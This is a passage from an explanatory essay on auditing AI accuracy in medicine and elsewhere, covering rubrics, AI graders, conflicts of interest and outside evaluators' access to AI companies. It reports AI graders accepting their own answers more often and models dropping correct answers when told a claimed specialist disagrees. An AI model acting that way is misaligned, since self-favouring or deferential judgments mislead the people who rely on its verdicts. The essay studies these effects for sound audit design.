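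The model also requires at least three marks per answer. Two physicians' marks provide only three independent proportions, but the model has to estimate five quantities: the share of wrong answers and two error rates for each physician. A third physician raises both numbers to seven, which is just enough. Most HealthBench cases have only two marks, which would be too few. Even with more marks, the model assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, so it would attribute the psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries to errors in their marking.

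### Agreeing on the rubric first

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, tests AI systems on the work of clinicians, such as writing notes and choosing treatments. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed, and at least three of them worked on each example, in three phases:

1. A physician creates the conversation, writes the rubric and rates the AI system's reply from 1 to 7.
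2. Another physician independently reviews the realism and difficulty of the conversation and the quality of the rubric.
3. In a final adjudication, physicians resolve ambiguities and confirm that the example is clinically accurate and relevant.

OpenAI narrowed 15,079 candidate examples to 525. About a third of these came from physicians who were trying to make the AI fail.

The physicians thus settle their disagreements about what a good answer should contain before anyone marks the answers. This is a sensible time to deal with vague criteria and missing facts, since one correction to the rubric applies to every system tested. But a reviewer who starts from a colleague's rubric may accept criteria they would not have written, and will find it harder to notice what is missing. If two physicians wrote separate rubrics for a sample of the conversations, the differences would show how much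 the benchmark depends on who writes the rubrics.

Physicians' differences over what belongs in an answer may well be large. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access wrote answers that scored only 43.7 out of 100 on these rubrics. Some of the lost points must reflect real omissions, but others may reflect reasonable differences of this kind.

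Psychiatry scores are another reason to examine the rubrics. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares AI models on several medical benchmarks, reports that ten leading models' scores on HealthBench Professional's psychiatry questions ranged from 23 to 70. Some models may be much worse at psychiatry than others. But if the rubrics follow one clinical philosophy, as C's marking did, models that happen to write in that style will score higher. Having psychiatrists with other outlooks re-mark a sample would show which explanation is right.

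The original HealthBench is also more sensitive to such disagreements than it used to be, because models now score so close together that a few disputed criteria can change their order. *InclusionMed* left it out of its index because the scores of eight models, from small to leading ones, had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points.

### Which disagreements to resolve and which to report

A panel should resolve a disagreement if more information or clearer wording would lead competent experts to the same mark. If they would still differ, the panel should report the split.

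| Disagreement | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | "Stopped in May" and "last dose on 12 May" | Treat the answers as equivalent |
| Oversight | One physician missed a laboratory result | Correct the mark |
| Missing information in the question | No weight given for a child's dose | Add a criterion for how the answer should handle the gap |
| Vague criterion | "Sets appropriate boundaries" | Divide it into specific criteria and mark again |
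| Unsettled evidence | Good trials contradict each other | Accept either view and report the split |
| Different values | How much a warning should count against a warm tone | Report the result under each standard |

The panel should resolve disagreements about serious harm first. If one physician thinks an answer could kill a patient and another sees nothing wrong, the panel needs to find out why, even if it still reports a split. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a signal for human review or more cautious behaviour by the AI system. They also suggest that experts declare their clinical philosophy before marking, so that readers can see how the scores vary with it.

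Reporting how the panel split preserves information that a vote or an average would discard, but it leaves the reader without a single figure. Auditors should therefore decide before marking starts how disputed answers will count towards the company's claim. They should also publish what the result would be under the other reasonable rules.

The myeloma study shows how much this can matter. In the run that the haematologist reviewed, the AI system's answer fully matched the reference answer on 354 of the 469 questions, or 75%. Giving it credit for the 11 questions on which the reference answer was wrong raises the figure to 78%. Those are factual corrections, so auditors should make them, provided they also check a sample of the matching answers for mistakes that the system and the reference share. Also accepting the 39 other answers that the haematologist considered defensible raises the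 figure to 86%. If the developer had advertised 80% accuracy, the audit's verdict would depend on whether those 39 answers counted as correct, so the report should give both figures.

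## Grading by AI models and judging answers better than the experts' own

A panel that settles disputes one at a time can mark a few hundred answers, but HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. A physician who spent a minute on each would need about 800 hours to mark one model's answers. OpenAI therefore has an AI model do the routine marking, and many other benchmarks also use AI graders.

### How an AI grader works

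Software sends the grader the user's question, the answer, one criterion from the rubric, and an instruction to check whether the answer meets that criterion. For the woman who is scared of needles, the criterion might be "Addresses her fear of needles". The grader returns "met" or "not met", often with a short explanation, and the software adds up the points. With an answer key instead of a rubric, the grader checks whether the answer means the same as the key.

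Specific criteria seem to help AI graders, as they help physicians. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, the scores of an AI grader that worked criterion by criterion correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a more general AI judge. Only two physicians took part, so these figures are rough.

### Checking the grader against physicians

To validate a grader, researchers ask physicians to mark a sample of the same answers, then compare how often the grader agrees with the physicians and how often the physicians agree with each other. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed among themselves. That is a modest standard, since physicians often disagree about HealthBench answers. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo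 and colleagues, 2026) reports that two physicians who judged the same 911 items for a Japanese version of the benchmark agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51.

Percent agreement can mislead with AI graders, as it can with human raters, because a grader that marked every item "met" would match 77% of the physicians' marks on HealthBench. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five graders on 6,853 items that physicians had marked. GPT-5 marked items "met" nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models did so too often. An auditor could therefore raise or lower a company's score considerably by choosing a different grader.

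A better measure is *macro-F1*. Researchers first calculate an F1 score for the "met" verdicts:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of criteria that both the grader and the physicians mark "met", FP the number that only the grader marks "met", and FN the number that only the physicians mark "met". Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for "met" and the equivalent score for "not met". The grader that marks every criterion "met" scores 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

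*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro-F1 to decide whether to accept its AI grader. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics independently marked 159 answers. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The grader was acceptable if it scored no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included their average. The second condition is too lenient, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval and makes a poor grader more likely to pass. Auditors should instead require the bottom of the interval to be above a fixed minimum.

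The most capable model isn't necessarily the best grader. On 82,500 decisions in *ClinConsensus*, the researchers' own grader had an average macro-F1 of 0.83, measured against the judgments of two groups of physicians. GPT-5.1 scored 0.76, slightly below Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

In the German study, Philipp and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.709 between each physician and the consensus of the other nine. The best of nine AI graders, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the consensus of all ten physicians, and the worst had 0.327. The best two graders marked every answer, even on the hardest questions, where physicians often declined to. An auditor therefore can't rely on an AI grader to flag the questions it can't mark reliably.

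Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, found a wider gap between a grader and the experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with medical experts on about 84% of 743 open-ended exam answers (kappa 0.649). It accepted 270 answers, while the experts accepted 220. The kappa among the experts was 0.92, but that figure comes from only 15 answers and leaves out one expert whose marks differed from the others'.

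A senior physician then reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The experts objected to false statements in unnecessary material and to medical terms that don't exist, some of them half Polish and half English. The grader's marks depended more on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference answer. Other disagreements were over answers that fitted a reasonable reading of the question but not the one the exam's writers intended. In all these cases an expert would mark better than this grader.

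### A jury of models in Johannesburg

In the most favourable of these studies, AI graders agreed with an expert panel more closely than other experts did. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used 300 patient records from a large public hospital in South Africa. Two specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each patient and then scored one AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. A jury of three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the same AI diagnoses against the specialists' own, and a second human panel scored 30 of them.

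The jury's scores for diagnostic accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 with the first panel's, compared with 0.40 for the second panel's. But with only 30 cases, the second panel's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66. Neither the jury nor the second panel had seen the patients' records, which the first panel had just studied. The comparison is therefore fair to both, but it doesn't show how well the jury would compare with physicians who had read the records.

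The jury was also about one point stricter than the first panel. This hardly affects a correlation but matters a great deal to an auditor checking a specific claim. Under weighted kappa, which penalises differences in strictness, the jury's lead over the second panel shrinks to 0.44 against 0.41. Bassett and colleagues used the panel's scores to adjust the jury's upwards, and an auditor would need a similar set of human marks to do the same.

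### Agreeing with people who are wrong

Agreement with physicians doesn't prove that an AI grader is right, just as agreement among human raters doesn't prove that they are. If physicians grade 90% of answers correctly, a perfect grader would agree with them 90% of the time, while a grader that made all the same mistakes would agree 100% of the time and appear more accurate.

Bassett and colleagues' study suggests that this is a real problem. Their most senior specialists re-diagnosed the 20 patients on whom the models and the expert panels had disagreed most. Measured against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten AI models scored higher than the original panels. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.29, compared with 2.57 for the panels. The researchers chose these cases for the disagreement, so the results don't show that the models were better across all 300 patients. The senior specialists had also seen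 the models' and the panels' diagnoses. But the models had originally scored worst on these cases, and some of those low scores were probably due to the panels' mistakes.

Using several AI graders may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models from three companies with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. When one decision model was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86% and 48%. More expensive language models also made the same errors.

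"Wrong" here means different from the human marks, which may be mistaken or follow unwritten conventions. Most of the material was also outside medicine, such as essays and casual conversations, but Philipp and colleagues found something similar with medical answers. Their best combination of graders, a group of five, had a kappa only 0.001 higher than the best single grader. Three models that agree may provide little more evidence than one, as with pharmacists who all consult Micromedex.

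A grader can also follow a rubric correctly even when the rubric is unsuitable. Hisada and colleagues compared a machine-translated version of HealthBench with one that physicians had adapted to Japanese healthcare. In a case about a cough syrup, replacing only the drug's name would have penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. Across 18 models, the grader changed its verdict on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording differed between versions, compared with 7.3% when it marked the same material again. The models' ranking changed little, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

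### Favouring one's own answers and deferring to experts

OpenAI's models have graded OpenAI's products on both versions of HealthBench. In the German study, four of five models accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other model families did, while the fifth accepted its own less often than they did. A model that gives a wrong answer because of a gap in its knowledge may accept that answer for the same reason, so the higher acceptance rates need not reflect favouritism. In South Africa, none of the jury's three models favoured its own diagnoses. The German graders were mostly small models on their lowest reasoning settings, which may explain the difference. An auditor should use a grader from another company where possible, and test the grader for this bias whichever company made it.

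An AI grader may also give more weight to an opinion that seems to come from a specialist. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence. After a model answered, the researchers told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason, and sometimes added that this assistant specialised in the field. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the critic was anonymous and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist.

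Changing an answer can also correct a mistake. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, revising them raises accuracy only if

(share of wrong answers changed) / (share of right answers changed) > a / (1 − a)

A model that starts at 90% accuracy must therefore change its wrong answers more than nine times as often as its right ones. After a specialist disagreed, all five models fell short of this threshold and lost between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on a smaller set, and only Claude Opus 4.8 passed the threshold.

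Much of the loss of accuracy came from disagreement itself. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the specialist label changed accuracy by between -5.2 and +2.4 points. When both sources gave the same argument, the label made three models change their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often, and the newer models about 2 points more often. These models were answering questions, not grading, so the effect on graders may differ. But auditors should still hide authors' names, credentials and other graders' verdicts from an AI grader, because doing so has no drawback.

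### When physicians can't improve the answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to write responses to HealthBench conversations, with and without a model's answers to work from. With models from September 2024, physicians who edited the models' answers improved them, while those who worked alone scored lowest. By April 2025, answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored as well without physicians' edits as with them.

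On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that these physicians answered questions in their own specialties.

OpenAI built the test, and its own GPT-5.4 graded the answers. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 without the clinicians' workspace, 4.4 points above the physicians. A bias like the one in the German study might explain a lead that small, but is less likely to explain the clinical version's lead of 15.3 points. Rubric points and shares of accepted answers aren't directly comparable, though. Physicians also don't usually write long chat replies, so they may leave out things they know. The scoring deducts about 1.5 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which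 limits the advantage of writing more.

A later comparison, reported in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), used physicians rather than an AI model as graders. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by physicians. The panel also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. OpenAI ran this study too and does not mention hiding from the panel who wrote each response, but the result makes it hard to attribute the models' lead entirely to biased AI graders.

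*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models in 324 simulated sessions that required them to interpret a physician's brief requests, question a patient and search medical records. The models were still unreliable at combining these tasks, so writing better answers than physicians doesn't show that they are better at a physician's job. An auditor who writes worse advice than a system may therefore still be better at noticing when the system has misread a patient's record.

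### What a weaker auditor can measure

An auditor who is less accurate than a system can still find many of its mistakes. Suppose a drug assistant answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a pharmacist answers 85% correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. On 2,000 questions, the results would be:

| | Assistant is right | Assistant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist agrees | 1,615 | 15 |
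| Pharmacist disagrees | 285 | 85 |

The pharmacist objects to 370 answers but is right about only 85 of them. Counting every objection as an error would put the assistant's accuracy at 81.5% instead of 95%. Overruling the assistant whenever the pharmacist objects would reduce accuracy to 85%, as Tang and Lin's rule predicts. The pharmacist rejects wrong answers 5.7 times as often as right ones (85% against 15%), but the ratio would have to exceed 19 for overruling to improve accuracy.

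But the 370 objections cover 85 of the assistant's 100 errors. The pharmacist's disagreement is therefore a good reason to investigate an answer, but not enough to mark it wrong.

The pharmacist can also estimate the assistant's error rate with the formula for wrong answer keys, (*F* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). The pharmacist objects to 18.5% of all answers (*F*), 15% of the right ones (*f*) and 85% of the wrong ones (*d*), so the estimate is 0.035 / 0.70, or 5%. If the pharmacist thought that *f* was 13%, the estimate would be 7.6%. A weaker auditor needs to know their own error rates more precisely, which takes a large test on questions with settled answers. The method also fails if the pharmacist and the assistant share misconceptions, because the pharmacist will then accept more of the wrong answers.

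To be qualified to audit a system more capable than they are, a person needs known error rates and a way to investigate objections without knowing more than the system does.

### Tracing sources

People can often check an answer they couldn't have written. A lawyer who wouldn't have found *Robers* can read the opinion and see that Westlaw's assistant got the ruling backwards. If a system gives the exact passage behind each claim, the auditor only has to judge whether the passage is trustworthy and supports the claim. This still takes training in the field, but less than finding the answer would.

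OpenAI had three physicians independently name the correct sources for each of 355 examples. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than physicians did. The result shows that it found suitable documents, but an auditor would still have to check that it reported them accurately. Tracing sources also won't reveal what an answer leaves out, such as a warning that the patient's kidney disease makes a drug dangerous.

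### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check an argument that no person has followed. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A proof-checking program confirmed that each step follows from the ones before it.

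The program can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Someone has to read the statement and confirm that its equations are the Navier–Stokes equations, that the fluid starts with a smooth flow and finite energy, and that the outside force stays smooth. If an error in the definitions allowed the force to become infinite, infinite speeds would be unsurprising, but the program would still accept the proof. The reader must also check that the proof assumes nothing unproved beyond the standard axioms.

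In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). It also has a computer-checkable version. Someone who read only the headlines might think it establishes the same thing as the proof that uses an outside force. An auditor needs to understand fluid equations and the checker's language well enough to see the difference, but doesn't need to be able to devise either proof.

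Few claims in medicine, law or history can be stated this precisely. A program could check the arithmetic in a recommended dose, but not whether the patient should take the drug.

### Real-world outcomes

Patients' outcomes can show that even an eminent expert was wrong. Bassett and colleagues scored every diagnosis against specialists' opinions, so their study can't show which diagnoses would have led to better recoveries. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some wards to use an AI system and comparing their patients' health with that of patients on the other wards.

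Such trials are slow and need many patients. To detect a fall in serious bleeding from 3% to 2%, researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. By the time they finished, the company might have replaced the model. Outcomes also depend on how people use a system. Du and colleagues cite a randomised study in which models answered medical questions well on their own but did not improve their users' performance.

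Companies can monitor use more quickly, but they usually don't measure outcomes. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the starting rate, and a flag isn't evidence that anyone was harmed. An auditor would need to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged responses and follow up with some of the people who received them.

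### Experts assisted by AI

An AI assistant can search for evidence and point out possible mistakes that the expert would have missed, as FutureHouse's literature agent did for chemistry and biology. The assistant should give the expert something to check, such as a passage, a calculation or a laboratory result, because the expert may be unable to assess a verdict given without evidence. It should also come from a different company than the audited system, although Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that this won't remove all the errors the two systems share.

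As in a panel discussion, experts should record their own verdicts before they see the assistant's, and explain any change. Otherwise nobody can tell whether they found an error themselves, checked the assistant's evidence or deferred to the assistant. The auditors can then compare assisted and unassisted experts on answers the auditors already know to be right or wrong. The assistance is worth using if the experts catch more of the wrong answers without rejecting many more of the right ones.

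## Conflicts of interest and who chooses the auditor

Pharmacists who audit an AI drug assistant may know their subject and mark carefully, but still judge it too leniently if the company that makes it chose them, pays them and might hire them again. Some conflicts of interest can bias a result even when every auditor is honest.

### Where a stake can enter

A company's first opportunity to influence an audit is in choosing the auditors. Suppose its AI assistant answers 93% of questions correctly, and the company hires five honest auditors who each test it on 200 new questions. Each auditor has about a one in six chance of measuring 95% or more by luck. If the company publishes only the best result, it has a 60% chance of being able to advertise an audited accuracy of at least 95%. It could also choose a lenient marker, like the clinician who accepted 70% of a set of AI answers when a colleague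 accepted only 52% of the same answers.

Payment creates a conflict of interest mostly because auditors may want more work from the company they are auditing. A pharmacist who has already received a fee can't lose it by reporting bad results, but may lose future contracts. An evaluation specialist may hope for a job at the company, which is likely to pay better than a nonprofit.

A company can also refuse access, as vendors of legal research tools have done, or grant it with conditions. If it writes the test, it can choose topics its system handles well. If it can edit the report, it can remove the worst examples. Even a right to delay publication helps the company, because it may have replaced the model by the time the report appears and can then call the findings out of date.

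An auditor who refuses payment from the company can still be biased by other stakes in the result. A researcher who has argued for years that language models can't reason would find a high score embarrassing, and someone who has predicted that these models will soon replace lawyers would be pleased by it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat required industrial plants with high pollution potential to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator. They randomly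 selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random 20% of the measurement sites and took the readings again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

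Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. The false reports therefore didn't come from a lack of skill, and checking the auditors' credentials or testing their ability wouldn't have prevented them.

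The experiment can't show which of the four parts did the most good, because the researchers introduced the first three together for every auditor under the new system.

### Which parts carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment would suit accuracy audits well. A professional body or regulator could keep a list of tested pharmacists, choose auditors from it at random and pay them from a levy on AI companies. The company being audited would then have no influence over who audited it next.

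Back-checks of AI audits would be easier than those in Gujarat, because emissions change from day to day, while a second panel can mark exactly the same recorded AI answers. If the panel re-marks a random 20% of the answers, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that it will re-mark at least one of ten bad answers that an auditor knowingly passed.

Honest experts often disagree, however, so the second panel's marks are less authoritative than a repeated pollution reading. The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. Suppose an auditor and the second panel disagree on 40 answers. If they were equally strict, the auditor would be more generous on about 20 of them, and the chance of the auditor being more generous on 30 or more would be about 0.1%. Such an auditor might be lenient by temperament rather than biased toward the company, but the company's score would need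 correcting in either case.

The regulator's authority is the part of the Gujarat system that carries over least well. The plants had to accept an audit, while a company that sells a drug assistant can usually decline one. Even when an authority is involved, it may let the company choose the auditor. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies, for example, lets Pieces hire its own third-party auditor. Gujarat's plants obtained their false readings in the same way. The attorney general could have asked for the right to appoint the auditor and had the company pay a fixed fee.

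### Sponsored drug studies

Medicine has much more evidence on sponsorship, though it is weaker evidence of cause. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. It combined 75 papers that had compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the independently funded studies had favourable results, for instance, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

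The sponsored studies did no worse than others on standard checks of research methods, and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions were less likely to agree with their own results. Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks can't explain.

A sponsor can influence a study before those checks apply, by comparing its drug with a weak rival or measuring only the outcomes it expects to improve. It can also leave disappointing results unpublished. An AI company could do the same by testing its assistant against an old model, on easy questions, and publishing only if the score was good. Auditors asked to check only the marking would not detect this.

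Companies may also sponsor products that are more likely to work, which would explain some of the difference. Duflo and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning plants at random.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed original problems, and the leading models of the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. It later emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying.

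Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about it. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 of them.

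The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This isn't evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, the two tests covered different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. But outsiders had only a verbal promise that OpenAI hadn't trained on the problems, and Epoch AI could have avoided much of the suspicion by insisting on disclosure from the start.

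Holding back the solutions to 50 problems would reveal only fairly extensive leakage. If a model's true accuracy were about 25% on both those 50 problems and the other 250, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on the two groups. A developer that wants to fund a benchmark should do so without seeing or owning the questions.

### Paid experts and professional pride

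Developers need specialists to write and mark their tests, and specialists reasonably expect payment. Companies such as Scale AI and Mercor recruit physicians, lawyers and scientists to produce material for training and testing AI models. Scale AI also helped to organise Humanity's Last Exam, which ranks models made by some of its customers. In June 2025, after the exam's release, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI.

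A physician who earns an hourly fee and doesn't know which model wrote an answer has little opportunity to favour the client. The client has more influence over what the physician works on than over how the physician judges each answer. OpenAI recruited the physicians behind HealthBench and decided how they would build it. In HealthBench Professional, the physician who wrote a rubric also rated a reply. If that reply came from an OpenAI model, it could have influenced the physician's idea of what a good answer includes. Auditors could test for this by having physicians with no OpenAI contract write rubrics for the same conversations before seeing any reply.

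Members of a profession also have an interest in how AI compares with them. Physicians might mark an AI's answers harshly because it threatens their income or status, or generously because it could save them hours of paperwork. A rubric can serve the profession's interests without anyone intending it to. HealthBench's sample rubric on insulin gives 4 of its 22 points for advising the woman to consult her doctor, which is sensible advice but also benefits doctors.

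In an experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024), members of the public rated the same medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed that it came from an AI system, with or without a physician's help. The study doesn't show that physicians share this bias, but it is a good reason to hide from raters who wrote each answer. Raters may still guess from the style, particularly if the AI's answers are much longer. A panel comparing AI with physicians could include nurses, pharmacists and patients for the criteria they can judge.

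### The terms that AI companies offer

Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to internal systems in late 2026. These evaluators study model safety rather than accuracy in medicine or law, but the terms of their access show what developers are willing to accept.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

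Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. Redactions mattered much less in a pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's report on the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

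Readers of the later assessment must rely on METR's judgment much more than readers of an accuracy audit should have to rely on a pharmacist's. A drug assistant's answers to customers aren't trade secrets, so while the auditors may need to protect patients' details and keep some questions private for later tests, they have little reason to let the company remove anything else.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any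 authority it has given METR. The last objection seems the most serious, because disclosing social ties is within METR's control, but it can't make Anthropic keep giving it access after a harsh report.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, has closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better but said that neither exists yet. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it could manage without Anthropic's money. But it is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and a damning evaluation of Claude would raise questions about its own purchase.

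OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

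Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Accuracy auditors should copy this practice, because a refusal can itself be informative. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI.

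Critics told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessor Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

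Accuracy auditors can buy the product themselves, ideally without telling the company, which could otherwise give them a better version than its customers get. The company should have a short deadline, such as two weeks, to reply to the draft report, and should only be able to correct facts.

### Safeguards and grades of independence

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against auditors serving the interests of AI companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between an AI company and an auditing firm, in either direction, would have to wait before working on that company's audits. Several firms could work together when no single firm has all the necessary expertise. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make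 them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Under the paper's proposal, auditors would choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. A nonprofit body would oversee them and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. The paper suggests modelling this body on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if its proposals were adopted. That doesn't make the safeguards less sensible, but the oversight body should include people who don't audit for a living.

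Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence instead of calling it independent or not. They designed the system for audits of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What AI components do the auditor and the audited system share? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
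|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, settings and tools | The audited system itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | The provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody, once the records are sealed |
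| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI model, or checks that need no AI | Nobody, even before sealing |

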